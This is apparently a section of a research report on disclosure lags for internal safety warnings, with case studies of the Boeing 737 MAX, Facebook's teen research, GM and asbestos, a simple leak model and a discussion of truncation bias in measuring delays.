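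### What came out between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on what to do if a faulty sensor caused the nose to drop. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned of "possible impact with terrain", according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Neither document named the MCAS software, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Airlines kept asking questions, so Boeing sent them a description of MCAS on 10 November. The press reported the story within two days.

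On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. They called MCAS "a little bit of software" and expected to finish changing it in about six weeks. They did not mention the ten-second test, and may not have known about it. As late as 30 January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect flight safety, and proposed requiring pilots only to read about it.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots correctly diagnosed the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, but could not regain control. Telling pilots about MCAS had therefore not been enough to make the plane safe. The test result cast doubt on whether pilots could react in time, so it might have persuaded airlines or regulators to ground the plane.

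The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The second crash also prompted the House investigation, which collected about 600,000 pages of records. The 2012 test, Forkner's messages from 2016 and Pierson's email from 2018 all became public within eight weeks in late 2019. The crashes largely determined when the warnings came out, so the length of each delay depends mostly on how early somebody wrote the warning down.

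### The FAA's own warning

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many more fatal crashes the MAX would have if it kept flying under the emergency directive without any repair to MCAS. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. They estimated that a fleet of 4,800 planes would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. An FAA review board considered the estimate on 11 December. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

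The decision looks less reckless if one considers only the months until the repair. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, 15 crashes amount to

15 / (4,800 × 30) = 0.000104 crashes per plane per year

At the rate Boeing was delivering planes, an average of roughly 400 would have been in service during those seven months. The expected number of crashes was then

400 × 7/12 × 0.000104 = 0.024

or a chance of about one in 41. An official might have thought that tolerable for a short time, though passengers might not have. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten had failed to respond correctly, the chance would have been about one in five. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered the FAA's assumption far too optimistic, given that Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly. The second crash came three months after the board met.

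The estimate became public at a House hearing on 11 December 2019, exactly a year after the board considered it. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, had told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Ten months later, he said he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, so it may never have reached the top of the agency. At the December hearing the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, said the agency had not really known the root cause of the crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote that by the time the FAA issued its emergency directive, it had decided that MCAS needed a design change.

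The FAA also never published its review of how it had certified MCAS. Its staff found Boeing's safety assessment too unclear for an independent reviewer to fully understand MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. Yet they found no breach of the rules in their draft, dated 8 February 2019. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second plane crashed.

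A regulator that has approved a product has its own reason to keep quiet about a danger, because disclosure can lead people to question the approval. It may also fear that a rough estimate will cause needless alarm. But if the FAA had published its estimate, pilots and engineers outside the agency could have challenged the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly.

| Date | Warning | Escalation delay | Notification delay | Publication delay | Disclosure lag |
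|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2016 | Forkner's messages | none, as he dealt with the FAA himself | 2 years 11 months | 1 day | 2 years 11 months |
| 10 August 2017 | Problem report on the alert | 1 month at most | about 14 months | about 6 months | almost 21 months |
| 9 June 2018 | Pierson's email | none | 18 months at most | the remainder of the 18 months | 18 months |
| 3 December 2018 | FAA's crash estimate | 8 days to the review board | 1 year | none | 1 year |

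For the FAA's estimate, the affected parties were the airlines, pilots and passengers, so notification and publication fell on the same day.

### Hidden or scattered

A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". The alert is the best evidence. Several employees knew pilots lacked it, and Boeing drafted a notice saying so, yet the company kept delivering planes without telling anyone. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told Congress he was not sure why the company had not notified its customers.

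The evidence against Forkner includes his request on 17 January 2017, two months after he sent his messages, that the FAA delete MCAS from its report on pilot training. The FAA agreed. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner of fraud. His lawyers said that the messages described a malfunctioning simulator, and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. A faulty simulator could explain why MCAS was "running rampant", but the software did operate at low speed on the plane itself. The second claim fits his word "unknowingly", but it cannot excuse his silence after November 2016. Prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but the acquittal does not show that the FAA's training officials had the information they needed.

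The Inspector General's findings support a less sinister explanation. FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Knowledge was just as patchy inside Boeing, where Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. This resembles the structural secrecy at NASA. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the House committee's senior Republicans also say that the FAA followed its certification process and that the underlying assumptions need to be reexamined.

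Each explanation probably fits some of the warnings. Scattered knowledge can explain why nobody connected the single sensor, the repeated activation and the test pilot's slow reaction. It cannot explain the failure to tell the airlines about the alert, because the people who discussed the alert had all the facts they needed. Boeing also helped scatter the knowledge. American Machinist quotes the Inspector General's finding that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA, because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing system. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to present it that way.

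### The criminal case

Boeing itself never stood trial. Under the 2021 settlement, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. In 2024, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken those terms. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December.

In 2025 the Justice Department changed course, agreed not to prosecute Boeing and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. He did so that November, although he disagreed with the department's decision. Wicho (2025), in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*, concludes that Boeing has probably escaped a trial for good. A trial could have made more of Boeing's internal records public and forced its managers to explain under oath why the notice about the alert never went out.

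## Warnings made public by employees: Facebook's internal research

An employee copied Facebook's internal research on teenagers, and the public read about it in September 2021, 22 months after researchers had presented it inside the company. No accident forced the release, whereas most of Boeing's internal warnings came out because two planes crashed and investigators then demanded the files. A related Facebook experiment that did not leak stayed secret for about five years, until lawyers obtained the records in a lawsuit.

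### What the researchers found

In November 2019, researchers at Instagram, which Facebook owns, showed colleagues the results of a survey in six countries. Each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random from a longer list about painful experiences such as loneliness or unhappiness with their body. Anyone who answered yes was then asked more about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse. One slide was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

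The headline left out that "one in three" referred only to girls who had already reported a problem with body image in the past 30 days. Of those girls, 22 percent thought Instagram had made them feel better about it and 45.5 percent saw no effect, which leaves 32.5 percent who thought it had made them feel worse. Fewer than 150 girls answered the question, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. The sample was not random, and even with a random sample of 150, the true share could be between about 25 and 40 percent.

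In other Facebook research from the same year, 40 teenagers in focus groups who were struggling with their mood or self-esteem blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression. In a separate survey of about 2,600 teenagers in Britain and the United States, among those with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of the British and 6 percent of the American users traced the thoughts to Instagram, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported. Later studies were larger. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, an online collection of the leaked slides, includes a February 2021 report on how people compare their looks with others', based on 50,590 users in ten countries.

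The 2019 slides count as an internal warning because they are dated and name a serious harm. Facebook's executives sounded much less worried in public. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told Congress that social apps can benefit mental health. Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the effect on teenagers was probably "quite small".

### Haugen's documents

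Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team working on election misinformation. The company dissolved the team in December 2020. Over the next few months, Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, where staff could look up research unrelated to their own jobs. She left in May 2021 and gave the documents to The Wall Street Journal, which published its article on Instagram on 14 September. She also sent them to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors.

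The newspaper reported that a presentation to Zuckerberg in 2020 cited the research, so the escalation delay was at most about a year. Notification delay made up most of the rest, because parents and teenagers learned of the findings from the press. In the last four months, after Haugen had left with the documents, she and the reporters prepared to publish.

### Whether the slides showed harm

Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, replied on 26 September in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the research did not measure cause and effect. She also pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, all except body image, more of the affected girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt. About 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Three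 days later, Facebook published two of the slide decks with a critical note beside almost every slide, and called the causal wording of some of its headlines "myopic".

Independent researchers shared some of these doubts. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies teenagers' use of technology, said of the field's large peer-reviewed studies, "It's mostly null" (Michigan Public, 2021). The leaked studies were not peer-reviewed, and Facebook noted in another deck that surveying only Instagram users allows no comparison with teenagers who do not use it.

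Facebook was right that the survey could not show that Instagram harmed girls' body image, because it relied on the girls' own opinions. For the same reason, it could not show that Instagram relieved their loneliness. Measuring cause and effect requires an experiment, and Facebook had tried one the year before.

### The experiment that came out in court

In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, company scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Facebook ended the project and did not publish the result. The public learned of it in November 2025 from court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts, reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filings quote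 an employee who compared keeping quiet about the findings to what the tobacco companies had done.

Meta, as Facebook has called itself since October 2021, disputes that the experiment showed any harm. No experiment of this kind can hide from people whether they are using Facebook, and those who expect to feel better after giving it up may report that they do. According to Legal Reader, company spokesman Andy Stone said that Mercury was a pilot meant to overcome this problem and that it ended because the attempt failed. The weakness is real, but a company can publish a weak result and explain its weaknesses, as Facebook later did with the leaked surveys.

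*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues outside Facebook, had meanwhile reported a similar experiment. The researchers recruited about 2,700 Facebook users and paid some of them to stay off the site for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. Those who stayed off reported slightly better well-being. Anyone who followed the research could therefore have known about the possible harm before 2025, but not that Facebook had obtained a similar result. As in the tobacco cases, this report measures the lag up to when the company's own evidence became public.

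### The trials of 2026

The leak helped bring about some of the lawsuits. Ortutay (2026) recounts in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that a group of state attorneys general investigated Meta after the 2021 newspaper reports. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023. EPIC, a privacy group, says the states relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, which they obtained through legal discovery.

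On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after one against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jurors saw an internal Meta diagram, reproduced in Lanier's *Written Testimony* (2026), of a feedback loop between social media use and poor mental health. The diagram has no date, so it cannot be used to measure how long the warning took to become public. The judge upheld the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

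Other cases ended before a jury decided them. In May, Meta settled the first federal school district case due for trial, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). In July, a Florida teenager dropped a claim against the company days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

The states' trial against Meta opened on 18 August 2026. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that internal studies had found far more harmful experiences among young users than the company admitted (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Eight days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of its apps. The judge approved the deal the same day (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*). The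 sum is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

### Two routes out of one company

Employees have exposed other Meta research since 2021. Béjar wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021 about how often teenagers experienced unwanted sexual advances and bullying on Instagram. His findings were public by the time he testified to the Senate on 7 November 2023 (Rappler).

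In May 2025 a group of current and former employees gave Congress thousands of pages, mostly about virtual reality (VR) headsets. The Washington Post's *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (2025) made their main contents public on 8 September. The oldest warning was a message-board post from April 2017 entitled "We have a child problem and it's probably time to talk about it". Its writer worried that children under 13 were using the headsets against the rules and that the company might be breaking a privacy law. The post is a borderline case of a safety warning because it described the legal risk more clearly than the risk to children.

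Jason Sattizahn, a researcher in the group, later measured harm to users more directly. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), 44 percent of VR users surveyed reported some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39 percent reported. The share who reported physical sexual advances, 14 percent, is a better measure of serious harm.

| Date | Internal record | Route | Public by | Disclosure lag |
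|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Post on children using VR headsets | Employees | 8 September 2025 | 8 years 5 months |
| November 2019 | Slides on Instagram and body image | Employee | 14 September 2021 | 22 months |
| 2020 | Project Mercury | Legal discovery | November 2025 | about 5 years |
| 5 October 2021 | Béjar's email to executives | Former employee | 7 November 2023 at the latest | 2 years 1 month |

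The fairest comparison is between the Instagram slides and Mercury, which came from the same company at about the same time and concerned similar harms. The leak was about three years faster than the court route. But this is only one pair, and the VR post shows that disclosure by employees can take longer than disclosure through a court. The two routes were also not independent, because without Haugen's leak, the states might have sued later or not at all, and Mercury might still be secret.

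Legal discovery is slow partly because someone has to suspect harm, sue and defeat the company's attempts to have the case dismissed before seeing any documents. An employee can make a warning public without going through these steps, but may never decide to do so.

### How long until somebody talks

A simple model shows how the number of people who know a secret affects how long it lasts. Suppose N people know about a danger, and each has the same small chance p of disclosing it in any year. The chance that all of them have stayed silent after t years is (1 − p)^(N × t), which is close to e^(−N × p × t). Setting this to one half gives the median wait:

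t = ln 2 / (N × p) ≈ 0.69 / (N × p)

If 200 people know about a warning and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of making it public, the median wait is about 3.5 years (0.69 / 0.2). If only 20 people know, the median wait is about 35 years.

The model assumes that people decide independently, that their number and willingness to speak stay constant, and that a single disclosure is enough for the public to learn of the danger. Its least realistic assumption is that everyone is equally willing to speak. If instead one employee in 100 had a 10 percent chance of speaking each year and the rest never spoke, the average chance would still be 0.1 percent. With 200 people, the median wait would rise only slightly, to about four years. But a random group of 20 would have an 82 percent chance of including nobody willing to speak, so most such groups would keep the secret for as long as their members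 stayed the same. Limiting a secret to a few people may therefore protect it much better than the simple formula suggests.

Employees' willingness to speak out also changes with events. Haugen started copying documents after Facebook broke up her team, and a decision like that can push many people towards speaking out at the same time. A first leak might encourage others to follow, or frighten them if the company punishes the leaker.

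The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to argue that large conspiracies could not stay secret. He estimated p from three real secrets, treating the time that each had lasted as the median wait:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (30,000 people and about six years)
- the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men's syphilis untreated (6,700 people and about 25 years)
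- flawed forensic work at the FBI (500 people and about six years)

The first two gave a yearly chance of about four in a million per person, and the FBI case about one in 4,000. For a secret shared by 200 people, the median wait would be about 850 years at the lower rate and about 14 years at the higher one. Because the estimates differ so much, the method is of little use for predicting any particular case.

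Grimes could only use secrets that had come out, which probably made people look more likely to leak than they are. He also counted whole workforces, although most of the NSA's 30,000 staff would have known nothing about PRISM. This made each person look less likely to leak, and nobody knows which error is larger.

His formula also wrongly treats the chance that at least one person leaks within a year as the number of leaks expected per year, so that number can never exceed one, however many people know. For a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people, he calculated a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. With the same p, the simpler model above reaches that chance in 1.8 years. For small groups the two models agree closely.

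The estimated chance that any one person will leak a warning depends heavily on who is counted. If the 22 months that Facebook's slides took to become public were typical, N × p would be about 0.38 a year. That is about six in a million for each of the company's roughly 60,000 employees, close to Grimes's lower figure, but about one in 500 if divided among 200 people who had studied the research. Haugen did not work on teenagers' mental health, so counting only the researchers would have left out the person who leaked their work.

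### What moves insiders to speak

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent of them, compared with 13 percent each for the press and industry regulators, 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC.

Rewards appear to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. The law applies often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

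Other researchers have tested rewards more directly. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, examined the effects of court rulings that made rewards easier to win in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share of the cases ended in settlements, which is evidence against the fear that money mainly attracts baseless claims. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, also found that rewards made people more likely to report a colleague who was harming the public and did little to weaken their other motives.

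Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel were more cautious about rewards in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010). They asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to imagined wrongdoing. Money mattered most when employees did not see the wrongdoing as very immoral. When they did see it that way, a reward could be unnecessary and might even discourage reporting. The result suggests that rewards may do least to encourage reporting of the gravest dangers, although people often misjudge what they would do in an imagined situation.

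Employees who speak out also risk their jobs. In 82 percent of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, that person alleged being fired, pushed out or given a much worse job as a result. Sattizahn says that Meta fired him in 2024 after disputes over restrictions on research. Haugen, Béjar, Sattizahn and Cayce Savage had all left the company by the time they testified. Savage, who led research on children's safety in VR, left in 2023 (Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*). Two members of Sattizahn's group who still worked at Meta kept their names out of the documents.

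If fear of losing their jobs keeps people quiet, they should report more when losing a job costs them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency when American states raised unemployment benefits. This is better evidence than a survey because the benefits changed for reasons unrelated to any one employer's conduct.

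Legal protection depends on what the insider reports and to whom. Federal law protects employees who report securities violations to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. Haugen's lawyers therefore argued that Facebook had misled its investors. No law prohibited a company from making teenagers feel worse about their bodies. Federal law also doesn't generally protect private-sector employees who give documents to a newspaper. These gaps are one reason lawmakers have begun to write separate protections for staff at AI companies.

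Companies often prefer that employees use an internal hotline, and there is some evidence that hotlines work. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million reports to the internal systems of American companies for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose staff used the systems one standard deviation more than average had about 7 percent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble, so hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

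For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct and met obstacles to reporting at about a fifth of them. Even a perfect hotline would have done little for Béjar, as for Ed Pierson at Boeing, because Béjar emailed the chief executive directly.

### Whether leaks make companies stop looking

The most serious objection to leaks is that companies may learn from them not to study the harm they cause. Zuckerberg drew roughly that lesson from The Wall Street Journal's report. In a September 2021 email, later unsealed in court, he suggested changing Meta's approach to research on such harm and remarked that Apple did not seem to study these questions (9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). The following month he publicly promised that Meta would keep doing research "because it's the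 right thing to do".

Six weeks after that promise, company lawyers gave VR researchers a presentation on how to reduce the risk of sensitive studies, according to The Washington Post. One method was to run a study under attorney-client privilege, copy lawyers on every email and share the findings only with people who needed them. A January 2023 memo advised researchers to consider rewording survey questions that might prompt people to describe bad experiences. Researchers also received guidance not to ask teenagers questions that could lead them to talk about dieting or body image, according to a document from Senator Blackburn's office. That guidance would have ruled out a survey like the one from 2019.

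In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told senators that after Haugen's leak, lawyers edited almost every report he published inside the company. He also said Meta removed questions about psychological harm from a VR study because the answers were too "risky" to know. Sattizahn and a colleague said that after an interview in Germany in April 2023, a manager ordered the deletion of a teenager's statement that adults had propositioned his younger brother.

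Meta denies that its lawyers edit results or decide which studies go ahead. It told The Washington Post that the changes after 2021 were meant to make research accurate, and that any deletion in Germany would have been to comply with privacy law. Stone also said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022. Sattizahn replies that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of those studies, and that the total means little if researchers cannot ask about harm. As a dismissed employee, he may have a grievance, and advice about privilege is ordinary legal practice. But the evidence for the guidance on survey questions does not depend on his memory, and the number of studies does not show what researchers were free to ask.

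The leak probably led to tighter control of research, given Zuckerberg's email and the timing of the lawyers' presentation. It cannot be the only cause of the restrictions, because Facebook had stopped Mercury in 2020, a year before any of Haugen's documents appeared. Sattizahn also says that Meta locked down internal discussion groups, which made it harder for staff to see research outside their own area. In the leak model, this lowers N and lengthens the wait for the next disclosure. Six employees still went to Congress in 2025, so the restrictions did not end leaks from the company.

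A leak can thus shorten the disclosure lag for research that already exists, but it can also lengthen the recognition delay for harms that nobody has yet studied. Discouraging leaks would be a poor answer, because secret research does little to help the teenagers it concerns. It might help more to remove the advantage companies gain by not studying harm. In 2021 Facebook faced hearings over what it had found, while companies that had studied their products less faced fewer questions. Haugen (2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*) asked the Senate for a rule giving outside researchers full access to the data, which would let them look for harm even if a company chose not to.

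Under the 2026 settlement, Meta must give an independent auditor broad access to its information, and the auditor may take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement also sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online (Scientific American). The auditor will mainly check whether Meta complies with the settlement, so finding new harms will depend largely on what data the foundation's researchers can get.

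## How long the delays were, and what the figures can show

In the five cases, the disclosure lag ranged from about six months to 45 years, and much of that spread depends on which document is used as the starting point. The table gives two starting points for each case. "Earliest" means the first record that meets the strict definition of an internal warning. "Clearest" means the record that describes the danger most plainly or has the best supporting evidence.

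| Case | Warning | Written | Reached regulator or affected party | Public | Route out | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, earliest | Marshall memo on gas leaks | 9 January 1978 | 9 February 1986 | 9 February 1986 | Leak to a newspaper | 8 years 1 month |
| Challenger, clearest | Boisjoly's memo | 31 July 1985 | 9 February 1986 | 9 February 1986 | Leak to a newspaper | 193 days |
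| Tobacco, earliest | Teague's survey | 1953 | 1998 at the latest | 1998 at the latest | Legal discovery | 45 years at most |
| Tobacco, clearest | Consultants' memo to Liggett & Myers | 1961 | 1988 | 1988 | Legal discovery | 27 years |
| Vioxx, earliest | Scolnick's email | 9 March 2000 | June 2000 (trial figures only) | 1 November 2004 | Newspaper | almost 4 years 8 months |
| Vioxx, clearest | Statistician's memo on deaths | 8 April 2001 | 2003 (full count of deaths) | 16 April 2008 at the latest | Legal discovery | 7 years at most |
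| 737 MAX, earliest | Email on the ten-second test | 1 November 2012 | 30 October 2019 at the latest | 30 October 2019 | Inquiry after the crashes | almost 7 years |
| 737 MAX, clearest | FAA's crash estimate | 3 December 2018 | 11 December 2019 | 11 December 2019 | Inquiry after the crashes | 1 year |
| Facebook, earliest | Slides on body image | November 2019 | 14 September 2021 at the latest | 14 September 2021 | Employee | 22 months |
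| Facebook, clearest | Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 at the latest | November 2025 | Legal discovery | about 5 years |

Some of these choices are debatable. The clearest warning about the 737 MAX came from the regulator. Boeing's own clearest warning, Ed Pierson's email, would give a delay of 18 months, but it was about the factory, not MCAS. Mercury counts as Facebook's clearest evidence because it was an experiment, although Meta disputes that it showed harm.

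Measuring from the clearest warning instead of the earliest makes the Challenger lag 15 times shorter and moves it from the second longest of the five to the shortest. Only tobacco keeps the same rank. The median lag is almost seven years from the earliest warnings and about five from the clearest. The corresponding means are 13 and 8 years, but without tobacco they fall to 5.4 and 3.4.

A looser definition of a first warning would change the order again. Counting the 2017 post about children using VR headsets would raise Facebook's lag from 22 months to 8 years 5 months, longer than Challenger's. An average of the five lags therefore means very little, though it is safe to say that lags of several years were common.

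At Merck and Facebook, the stronger evidence took longer to become public than the weaker evidence. Companies may guard their most damaging documents most closely, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### Other cases with usable dates

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other General Motors cars turned too easily. If the key slipped out of the "run" position, the car lost power and its airbags might not inflate. The specification required a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres. In February 2002 an engineer at the supplier, Delphi, reported torque as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. General Motors told the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, about the defect 12 years later, on 7 February 2014.

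A low torque reading shows a fault, but not that anyone could be hurt. The US Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* dates the company's deception from the spring of 2012, by which time some staff had connected the switch with the airbags. If the lag is counted from then, it is less than two years, and most of the previous decade becomes recognition delay.

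Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, call the whole episode an elaborate cover-up and attribute at least 100 deaths to the switch. Anton Valukas, the former prosecutor who investigated it for the company's board, instead found incompetence and neglect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that a single engineer had approved the switch. Neglect fits the early years better than concealment, which fits the last two.

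An older General Motors document took longer to become public. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey estimated that fuel fires after collisions killed 500 people a year in the company's cars, and put the cost at $2.40 per car. A company lawyer wrote in 1981 that Ivey's papers were among the most damaging that could ever come out. Jennings and Trautman report that the lawyer's comment surfaced through discovery in a Florida lawsuit in 1998, 17 years after he wrote it.

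The delay in the asbestos industry was even longer, at about 42 years. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be. Lawyers for sick workers obtained his letters in 1977. Doctors had already described asbestosis in print when Simpson wrote, so, as with tobacco, the manufacturers' views were the secret.

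The longest delays all ended in lawsuits. This is partly because lawsuits are slow, but it may also be because the warnings that stay secret longest are those that nothing else has exposed.

### Warnings that are still secret

Researchers can measure a delay only after the warning has become public. The resulting bias, called truncation, makes delays look shorter than they are. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study the time from infection to death during an epidemic, because they have dates only for people who have already died. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) reviews the methods for dealing with it.

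Suppose a secret warning has the same chance of coming out in any year, however old it is. Lags then follow an exponential distribution. If the true mean lag μ is 10 years, the share F of warnings written t = 10 years ago that has surfaced by now is

F = 1 − e^(−t/μ) = 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63

A researcher can see only this 63 percent. Their mean lag, m, can be worked out from the true mean, which is an average over the surfaced and the hidden warnings together. The hidden ones have already waited 10 years. Because their age makes no difference, they will wait another 10 on average, or 20 in total. Therefore

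μ = F × m + (1 − F) × (t + μ)

10 = 0.632 × m + 0.368 × 20

which gives m = 4.2 years, less than half the true mean. Rearranged for any t and μ, the formula is

m = μ − t × e^(−t/μ) / (1 − e^(−t/μ))

| Warnings written | Share that has surfaced | Mean lag of those that surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years ago | 26% | 1.4 years |
| 10 years ago | 63% | 4.2 years |
| 20 years ago | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 40 years ago | 98% | 9.3 years |

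From the top row to the bottom one, disclosure appears to become more than six times faster, although nothing has changed. Young organisations, including most AI developers, can only have produced short lags so far.

The effect is large in real data too. Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, researchers estimated the incubation period from 65 people who had left Wuhan. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) gives a mean of 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 with one. The correction also raised the estimated chance that symptoms would take more than 14 days to appear from 0.06 to 0.75 percent, which matters when setting the length of a quarantine.

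Statisticians correct for truncation by comparing each observed delay with the chance that a case of that age would have surfaced. This works well for incubation periods, which end within weeks, but badly for warnings that may stay secret longer than the observation period. In the exponential example, warnings from 10 years ago that have surfaced have a mean lag of 4.2 years if the true mean is 10 years, 4.7 if it is 30, and 4.9 if it is 100. These would be hard to distinguish with a few dozen cases. The share of warnings that has surfaced would differ greatly, at 63, 28 and 10 percent, but Seaman and colleagues show that the surfaced cases alone are not enough to estimate it.

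### How much stays hidden

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the share of corporate fraud that stays hidden. They used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, and they all had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for old frauds, and journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

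The researchers counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. They assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny had exposed every fraud among the Andersen clients. The share of fraud that comes to light in normal times is then

share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

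For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3 percent of the former Andersen clients and 1 percent of the others, the share detected would be one third. The actual estimates ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors uncovered to 0.52 for cases brought by the SEC. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two thirds of fraud stays hidden.

The scrutiny surely missed some frauds, which would make the hidden share even larger. Unusual dishonesty among Andersen's clients would matter more, because it would make the method overstate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. The researchers looked for signs of it in the years before the collapse and found none. They also found no significant gap between the groups from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded. The definition of fraud is a weaker point, because the preferred figure combines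 21 frauds uncovered by auditors with 168 corrections to company accounts, and a correction does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

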